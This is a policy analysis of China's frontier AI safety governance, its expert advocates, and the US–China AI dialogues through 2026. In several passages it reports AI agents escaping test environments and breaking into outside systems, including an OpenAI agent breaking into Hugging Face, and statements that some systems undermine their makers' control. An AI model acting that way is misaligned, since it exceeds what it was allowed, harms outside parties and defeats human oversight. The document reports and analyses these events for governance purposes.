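The optimistic reading is that Beijing has already done the difficult part. While trying to catch up with the United States, it has made private companies submit to tests before launch, accept long waits and withdraw products. If it can do this to control political speech, it could presumably do the same to reduce the risk of biological weapons.

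Chinese rules also tend to become more formal over time. TC260's requirements for generative AI began as a technical document and became a national standard in about 18 months. Rules for agents may be following the same path, from the policy of May 2026 to the mandatory standard now in preparation. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Outlook India that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

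In October 2025 a group of researchers proposed a way to go further without waiting for a new AI law. Beijing would require every frontier developer to do three things:

1. Publish a safety framework that says which capabilities trigger which precautions.
2. Test each new model for those capabilities before release.
3. Take the promised precautions if the tests find them.

California, New York and the European Union already require much of this, so Chinese officials would have models to copy.

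The legal basis for dangerous-capability tests would come from China's system for handling emergencies. In 2025, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. That year's National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law requires the government to prevent emergencies, prepare for them and watch for early signs, as well as deal with their aftermath. On this view, a dangerous-capability test is a form of emergency preparation, and the regulator that already checks models for forbidden speech could also check that these tests were done.

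The proposal is convincing on legal authority, but less so on expertise. An official can quickly check how a chatbot answers a forbidden question, but testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen takes biologists, secure facilities and considerable judgement. China has people who could do this, including at Shanghai AI Laboratory, which already tests models for several frontier risks. The regulator would have to bring them into the approval process.

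Even if the law required Chinese developers to publish safety frameworks, a developer could publish one as weak as xAI's unless the regulator set minimum thresholds or had the power to reject it.

Some Chinese lawyers think the existing powers are not enough. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a law that would let the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival. The criteria would be strict, to prevent abuse. AI Safety in China reports that he sees no consensus among Chinese lawyers on the need for a comprehensive AI law, and that the legislature does not treat one as urgent. That makes relying on existing law more attractive, but it also suggests that few people in power see a need to act quickly.

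### The case that Beijing pays only for political control

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. They argue that a state able to enforce 31 categories of acceptable speech could have enforced a test for help with biological weapons at any time since 2023, and that it must not have done so because it isn't interested. Qian writes that the registry exists to monitor AI's impact on public discourse and social stability. Its failure to record new versions fits that purpose well, because a new version matters much less to a regulator worried about what a model says about the Communist Party than to one worried about what it can do.

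Official priorities partly support this view. In its November 2025 report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology gave loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it expected the harm to be very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also said that foreign safety tests tend to stress frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. The academy's own benchmark narrowed for a time. In April 2024 it covered power-seeking and hostility to humanity, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, or made-up facts, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

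Economic targets may also weaken existing rules. Lingua Sinica cites a State Council goal of 70 per cent AI penetration of China's society and economy within two years. A local official whose career depends on AI adoption has little reason to delay a promising company. Provincial governments have often set safety aside to meet such goals, as many did with environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

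China's AI rules do more than enforce political control. The rules on companion chatbots protect lonely or suicidal users, and the labelling rules protect people from fraud as well as protecting the government's reputation. The AI Safety Index's reviewers also credited Chinese companies with stronger baseline accountability on some indicators because of labelling and incident reporting. These protections have little to do with pathogens or runaway agents, but they impose compliance costs that most American developers do not bear under federal law.

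Much of the sceptics' evidence also dates from 2025, before the summer when AI agents broke into real companies. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack outside systems, Outlook India reports. The framework released two weeks later discusses the same danger at length. Official concern has grown, but so far officials have issued more guidance than obligations.

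The mandatory standard for agents will be a better guide to Beijing's intentions than another version of the framework. It would impose a frontier safety duty if it required developers to prove that an agent stops when told to, test each new version, and withhold any version that fails. If the standard mostly covers forbidden output and user consent, that will be evidence for the sceptics' view, even if officials often mention loss of control in speeches.

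## Who in China argues for frontier AI safety, and how much influence do they have?

China's best-known advocates of frontier AI safety are a small group of senior scientists, policy scholars and former officials. Some advise the government, and several belong to institutions that test models. None is known to have the power to make a Chinese developer delay or change a model. Regulators have that power, but they mostly test models for forbidden content.

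### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Many of these advocates work together through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which calls itself China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. It started in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Two think tanks under the industry ministry also took part, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which tests models and runs the Chinese industry commitments.

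*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces the association to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI in the late 2010s. In 2023, foreign organisers included prominent Chinese figures in the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and in a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. This made AI safety a more respectable subject in China, though it still came second to economic growth. After Britain and the United States founded safety institutes, the Chinese group built a body through which it could talk to them and which also suited Chinese politics.

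Its leading figures are well connected. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and holds senior posts at two of the founding institutions. Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

CnAISDA's leaders told foreigners that they had the government's support. Singer and colleagues found the claim credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at China's economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter on that year's World AI Conference, describes this as the first such confirmation by an official.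 "Support" could mean money, a formal mandate or only permission.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions, and it also advised the government. It did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models itself. Making it a network spared the government from choosing one institution over the others.

CnAISDA differs greatly from the British and American institutes, which are government bodies with their own testers and have both tested leading Chinese models. It is a coalition of people who have jobs elsewhere, and it is not known to have tested any model under its own name. The difference in legal powers is smaller, because the British and American institutes also began without a right to demand unreleased models and relied on developers agreeing to share them.

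CnAISDA's members can do some of this testing separately. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) disagree about how substantial Chinese safety work is in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of essays from the Asia Society, and Triolo is the more optimistic. He thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because the Chinese government often spreads work on a strategic technology across several overlapping institutions, as it has with semiconductors. He says Shanghai AI Laboratory builds most of the technical tools for testing models, while Xue's institute and one led by the scientist Zeng Yi, both in Beijing, work out which risks to test for and how to write standards for them.

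Triolo also finds little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand to see unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect what regulators approve. The laboratory trains its own frontier models, which gives its staff the skills to test other companies' models but also makes it a competitor, so Alibaba might reasonably hesitate to share its next model.

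### What CnAISDA has done since its launch

CnAISDA's first big public event was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time one of the conference's main sessions was explicitly about safety. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, warned at the session that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

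The session also produced the revised Chinese industry commitments. Five more companies signed, bringing the total to 22. The new signatories were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. The revision added promises to assess the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to take part in international discussions of safety. It does not define these frontier risks, and it dropped the earlier references to agents and robots.

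CAICT published 43 examples of how companies carry out the pledges, but Concordia AI found them too general to show what any one company does. CnAISDA had helped bring more companies into a voluntary scheme, but the new pledges would require little of them.

A year later, on 18 July 2026, the association held a closed-door evening meeting at the same conference. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that more than 70 people came, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three major risks: misuse, loss of control during long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" (presumably the weakening of people's ability to think). He also presented his Tsinghua team's progress on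 safety benchmarks and automated testing.

Other speakers covered safety benchmarks, the assessment of national AI capabilities and a "Safety Capability Maturity Model", presumably a scale for grading how well developed an organisation's safety practices are. The participants then discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards. The institute's account does not mention any developer agreeing to anything. It describes CnAISDA as "representing China", which fits what the Carnegie study found a year earlier.

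### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists have been much more specific about safety costs in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. Yao started the series with Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Each meeting ends with a joint statement.

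| Meeting | Leading participants | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell | Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yao, Geoffrey Hinton | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks; developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety |
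| Venice, September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Bengio, Hinton | Developers should show their governments that their systems will not cross the red lines, with independent audits and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yao, Xue, Fu, Bengio, Hinton | Safety assurances from developers, red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, and research on AI that is safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Yao, Zhang, Bengio, Russell | Tests before release, and delays where necessary, under a legal agreement |

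The Oxford and Beijing statements both specify how much developers should spend on safety. The one-third share would be a very large increase for most of them. Z.ai's Safety Center, for example, has more than ten technical staff. Twelve people would be a third of a 36-person research team, and Z.ai employs far more researchers than that. No leading Western developer has publicly adopted the one-third share either.

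The Venice meeting, from 6 to 8 September 2024, was about how to enforce the red lines from Beijing, the limits that no developer may cross, as IT-Online reported. The participants wanted developers to prove to their national authorities that their systems would stay within these limits. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a proposal to make access to markets depend on complying with global standards. A company that ignored the standards could then lose its foreign customers. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called on states to set up safety institutes and prepare for emergencies. China's own network of institutes followed five months later.

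The scientists' Shanghai statement was more urgent than their earlier ones, which had mostly treated the dangers as a future problem. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' attempts to control them.

The London statement would affect Chinese developers most directly. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the text in Chinese and English. The scientists predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to mount some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger tests and a delayed release. They wanted these thresholds written into a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

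The scientists considered delays especially important for open-weight models. They said developers of these models should also filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data. For closed models, they asked for stronger refusal training, identity checks and monitoring. Several American developers already do some of this. A Chinese company that depends on releasing its weights quickly would have to change more.

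The Chinese participants were therefore asking for more than Chinese law requires. Their position was also a little awkward politically. Kristy Loke, writing in Graylin and colleagues, says openness was central to Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference three months later. She expects Beijing to combine openness with some restrictions, so the two positions can probably be reconciled. Even so, scientists who only wanted to repeat official policy could have chosen a demand that fit it more easily.

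The signatures are still weak evidence that China would match Western spending on AI safety, because Yao and Zhang would not lose any customers if Alibaba had to delay a model by two months. Their willingness to sign shows what they believe, and perhaps what Beijing will let them say in public, but not what Alibaba or the government would give up for safety.

### Which executives sign?

Few people who run leading AI companies have signed these statements. Concordia AI names Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI who runs an American safety organisation, as the industry signatories from the Shanghai meeting. It names no executives from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, or from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These meetings are mainly for scientists and policy experts, so the absence of chief executives is not very surprising.

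Western executives have a better record of signing broader statements. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, a single sentence calling the problem a global priority. In September 2025, OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed a call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. But none of those three companies' leaders joined Z.ai's Zhang Peng in signing the October 2025 letter calling for a ban on superintelligence.

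Executives on both sides seem most willing to sign statements that would burden their own company least. The extinction statement contained no demands, and a ban on superintelligence would affect Z.ai's American rivals first. It would be more telling if the head of a leading Chinese open-weight developer endorsed the London proposal for legally required delays.

Company researchers and official Chinese experts do work together on more technical questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists a CAICT researcher among its contributors, alongside staff from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its priorities include ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Research priorities are much easier to agree on than who should slow down.

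### Chinese experts and the International AI Safety Report

Several of the same people contribute to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. For the February 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than 100 experts took part, and the independent experts had full control of the content. *International AI Safety Report 2026* names Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi as contributors and lists Zeng with the panel's national representatives.

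Chinese experts therefore helped write a shared report on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. This makes it harder to argue that Chinese scientists do not understand frontier risks, or that they consider these risks a Western invention. But the report summarises evidence and does not commit any government or company to spend money on safety. Beijing nominated an expert without promising to act on the conclusions.

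The American government backed the first edition but was less supportive of this one. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a blog post, quotes Bengio as saying that the United States gave feedback on drafts but "declined to sign the final version". Government participation in a scientific report is evidently a poor guide to what companies will do, since American developers made some of their largest sacrifices for safety in 2026, the same year their government's support for the report weakened.

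The number of Chinese statements and reports can also make support seem broader than it is. Yao is a leading figure in CnAISDA, has taken part in all five dialogues and contributed to the report. Xue and Zhang are also involved in more than one of these. Another document signed by the same few people adds little evidence about the rest of the Chinese AI industry.

### From statements to decisions

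If the advocates have influence, some of their ideas should appear later in rules, budgets or company decisions. The easiest case to trace is Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed that safety should advance in proportion to capabilities, with yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits. A year later, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework that puts this proposal into practice. Its red lines cover dangers including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and are similar to those the scientists had agreed on in Beijing.

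The dialogues and the laboratory's work also involved some of the same people. Researchers from the laboratory signed the Shanghai statement, as did Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse. The laboratory then tested 18 models against its own limits. Ideas from the safety community thus led to spending, at least part of it presumably from public funds. It is harder to tell whether the dialogues caused it, because Zhou and the scientists may have arrived at similar ideas separately. The laboratory's red lines don't bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

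The evidence of influence on the Chinese leadership is less detailed. Singer and colleagues thought that a 2025 speech by Xi showed signs of CnAISDA's influence. In April that year, the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top 24 officials, on AI. In July, he told the World AI Conference that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He also warned that companies or countries that rushed to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight.

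According to Concordia AI, Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. He may have given the Politburo the same warning in April, or he may have felt freer to discuss the subject after noticing that the leadership had become interested in it. Outsiders don't know what he said in the briefing. His speech shows that someone with access to the leaders shares these worries, but not that he persuaded them.

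*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' announcement of the Venice meeting, quotes someone as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements when writing policies and regulations, but the quotation does not name a regulation. Some of Beijing's recent guidance resembles the scientists' statements, especially the passages on deceptive models in the AI Safety Governance Framework. But its drafters cited incidents in the industry, and OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face may have influenced them more than any of the statements did.

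One official document has a fairly clear connection to expert work. In November 2025 the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control which described the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals as "increasingly prominent". The white paper referred to a workshop on this subject that China had recently hosted with the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may simply have wanted to highlight its own role in the workshop. The white paper did not mention AI risks in its sections on biological, nuclear and cyber matters, and it imposed no duties on developers.

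In the London statement, the scientists recommended delaying the release of open-weight models with advanced hacking abilities and filtering dangerous biology from training data. Two later company decisions came closest to this advice. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety tests, and in October Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. There is no evidence that either company acted because of the scientists, and Moonshot may have been responding to Beijing's proposed export controls instead.

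No public evidence shows that any of the five statements led to a binding Chinese rule or changed a developer's safety budget. Chinese policymaking is often secret, and advisers would not necessarily tell anyone whether they had changed an official's mind, so their silence doesn't show whether they succeeded.

### How closely does Beijing listen?

People who think these experts shape policy can point to their access to officials. Xue advises the State Council. In 2025 Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member, and Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology. Hinton had been speaking about loss of control all week, so he probably raised it in private too, although the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. China has no open lobbying or contested elections, so private access is one of the main ways to influence policy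 there.

The leadership's public statements have also changed. Singer and colleagues had proposed the July 2025 conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier risks and whether concrete commitments followed. That year Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI, but his message was much the same as the year before. In July 2026 Xi attended the conference for the first time (Jamestown Foundation, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, 2026). Triolo reports that safety was one of the two main themes of his speech. A leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

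The advocates have therefore done well on the first half of the test but much less well on the second. The conference's main result was a new World AI Cooperation Organization, founded by 29 countries. It focuses mostly on training, infrastructure and access to AI in developing countries.

Sceptics think these experts speak mainly to foreigners. CnAISDA debuted in Paris, its main function is representation abroad, and embassy officials attended its 2026 meeting. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government probably backed it mainly because China wanted a place in global discussions. They also think the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, which is compatible with the government's motive because a government may find sincere people useful for its diplomacy.

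Events within China also support the sceptics. In November 2025 Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises. The report's roughly 40 contributors warned of threats to "even human survival" and proposed international emergency procedures that could be used to suspend dangerous experiments and stop the deployment of a model. The conference's official summaries of its opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

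Similarly, CAICT's head, Yu, warned publicly about AI and weapons of mass destruction, but the academy's main AI safety report, a 58-page document released four months later, did not discuss these weapons. Although Yu runs the institution, he either could not get his warning into the report or did not try.

Graylin, who also attended the 2026 conference, describes the same indifference among developers. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The leading developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with the rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. This evidence is second-hand, comes from unnamed people, and predates the decisions by Z.ai and Moonshot. But it fits the lack of published frameworks and suggests that Yao and his colleagues have not yet persuaded the people who train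 the models.

Several of the people Graylin met blamed American export controls. They argued that developers short of chips have less computing power for safety tests and are more likely to skimp on safety. That is plausible for work that needs a lot of computing power, such as running agents through long hacking tasks. But a chip shortage doesn't explain why a company wouldn't write a safety framework or answer an outside researcher's emails, since these take almost no computing power. Developers with more chips also might not use them for safety.

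The access and the speeches show that the experts have helped to change what Chinese leaders say about AI. They have had less visible effect on what developers must pay for. They may have more influence on some risks than on others. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress with Chinese officials. He thinks there is a better chance for joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for hacking or for biological or chemical attacks. The London statement focused on hacking and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a future danger.

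## What has Beijing agreed to with Washington?

Beijing has agreed with Washington to hold talks on AI risks, to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. No published agreement between them requires a developer in either country to delay a model or spend more on safety, so none of them commits China to matching Western spending on AI safety.

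### Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and then-President Joe Biden agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) describes this as the precedent for a broader understanding on military AI that the Trump administration announced two years later.

Neither government gave up much by making this promise, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. The promise also applied to armed forces and did not affect what DeepSeek or OpenAI could build or sell. But it was specific enough that a government that let software launch a nuclear missile would plainly have broken it. Some of the later agreements are much vaguer.

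### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, in answer to a question at a daily press briefing, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the report of his remarks by China's state news agency, Xinhua, mentions no agenda or date for the talks.

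The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), says the two countries should build a relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Reciprocity here applies to the whole relationship, including trade, and does not refer specifically to sharing the costs of AI safety.

*Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals at the summit. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai (2026) considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the meeting had put the subject on a more practical footing. These views are compatible, since an agreement to start talking can be useful without being a major deal.

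### The September dialogue and incident channel

The first AI talks took place in New York in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese state television report carried by 华尔街见闻, a financial news site. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) adds that the Commerce Ministry planned to follow up through the same trade mechanism.

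This arrangement gives AI the attention of very senior officials who already meet regularly. Their talks also cover tariffs and export controls, so a trade dispute could delay work on safety. Neither man runs an agency that tests models. In China, the internet regulator decides whether a chatbot may launch, so a promise about testing would need its cooperation.

The White House published the results of the summit itself late on 25 September. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, there were three on AI:

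- The two countries would refer to AI as "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred term.
- A "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and would next meet by November.
- A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" would let the governments contact each other when something went wrong.

The Chinese version has the same dialogue and channel but uses the ordinary word for AI rather than "super intelligence". A photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin, above an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri (2026), calls them the China–US AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. For now the difference is mostly one of style, since Trump's administration seems to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. It could matter if officials have to decide which systems are covered, because the term usually means AI far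 more capable than people, and no such system was involved in the break-ins of 2026.

Both governments announced the incident channel, so it is the firmest of their AI agreements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the governments would tell each other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

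Several specialists told VOA, an American government-funded broadcaster, what a working channel would need. Paul Triolo, the consultant who was fairly optimistic about China's safety institutions, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and hire technical staff to handle the warnings.

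China is further along domestically because its incident-reporting rules already apply nationwide. A report under California's law goes to the state, and would still have to reach Washington before anyone could pass it to Beijing.

Setting the threshold is harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face might not have met that standard, although it was one of the year's most important warnings about loss of control. Triolo's trigger would have covered a similar incident if the target had been Chinese. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, wanted to separate research accidents from deliberate attacks with AI, and thought both presidents should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command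 systems.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could agree on. He thought China was close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which made cooperation harder.

### The November session

Each side had plans for the next round. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been short in September and that the countries would take up specific problems in November. It suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what happens if a country fails to report. It also proposes discussing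 AI in a broader framework that gives other countries a voice.

The proposal on missed reports is the most demanding in the article. It would oblige countries to report by imposing consequences for silence, whereas in September the two governments agreed only to open a line of communication. The account is close to the state but does not negotiate for it, so the article is evidence of what Chinese officials were considering, not of what they had offered.

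According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two governments to share their best methods for testing advanced models ahead of release, and for making sure that people stay in control of the technology. He said he wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" but warned that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China. In September he had suggested that future talks might cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

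The American and Chinese agendas overlap considerably. Both include AI that escapes control, and discussing how to test models would be of little use without some agreement on which behaviour is dangerous. Bessent's plan could also make later bargains easier, because countries that test in the same way can compare results. But developers could ignore what they learn from an exchange of practices. Bessent did not propose that Alibaba or Anthropic run any particular test, or hold back a model that failed one.

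It is unclear whether the session took place. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported shortly beforehand that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. No public account of a meeting on that date, or of any result, seems to have appeared by early December. The governments may have postponed the session or met without announcing it. There is also no public sign that the exchange of testing practices has begun.

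### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times (2026). China's Foreign Ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

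The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

Only the American side has described this understanding in public. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put it in a written statement after the talks. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems. Xi's general phrase about human control is consistent with what Bessent said, but also with many weaker promises.

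Bessent's words leave the scope uncertain, because "any military decisions" covers far more than "major military actions". Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

A strict version that required an officer to confirm every strike would slow both Chinese and American forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents. Accepting some loss of that speed would be some evidence about whether Beijing accepts limits on AI when Washington does too, but very little about whether Moonshot would delay its next model, because the limits would apply to armies.

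### Beijing's position on joint rules

Chinese officials consistently ask for human control and international rules. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well. He wanted the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

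Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main place for making those rules. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a journalist asked Guo in September whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Guo said that China supported the UN as the "main channel" and was willing to keep talking to the United States. A UN process would include countries that have no frontier developers and mostly want access to AI. That would make it an awkward place to settle how long OpenAI and DeepSeek should each delay a model, though it could give a settlement wider legitimacy.

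Guo used the phrase "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in the same answer. In Xinhua's account, these words describe the broader relationship that China wants with the United States, though Yeni Şafak treats them as the principles of the AI dialogue. The White House's May fact sheet has nearly the same phrase, without "respect". In Shenzhen, Xi applied all three words to cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and fraud, and then discussed AI separately. The phrase does not amount to an offer to match American spending on AI safety.

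In September Beijing also rejected calls to slow frontier development. That leaves room for other safety measures, such as more testing or restricted access, but for now it rules out a slowdown, the measure that matters most to the objection about losing the lead.

Some Chinese experts go further than their government. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks, including when training should slow down or stop. He asks American companies to disclose first. A bargain over delays would need such shared terms, since otherwise each government could claim that its own developers had not yet reached the point where they should slow down or stop.

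Liu has some grounds for asking the Americans to go first, since they have the strongest models and their agents caused the most serious known break-ins. American companies could reply that they already publish far more about their models than Chinese companies do, and that it is China's turn. The strength of that reply depends on what Liu wants them to disclose, because a system card reveals much less than a description of how a company trains its models. His article is an expert's proposal and doesn't commit Beijing to slowing anything down.

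Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements can delay a product, so they are closer to a shared burden than a warning channel is. The proposal is again one writer's suggestion, but its publication in a major Chinese magazine shows that people in China can discuss such requirements openly.

### Washington's position on joint rules

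The American government is even less willing to accept international rules. In Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump opposed "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" AI. VOA reports that he also called it "almost completely good", but conceded that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". At the September summit he had agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

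Bessent made a related argument after Shenzhen, saying that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. If he is right, a delay that shrinks the lead would itself reduce safety, and Washington would want a great deal from Beijing before accepting one. The argument is weaker for accidents. A larger American lead would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and the agents that broke in might have been even more capable.

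Washington has also continued to restrict China's access to chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, including chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, remained the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that they had ordered few of them.

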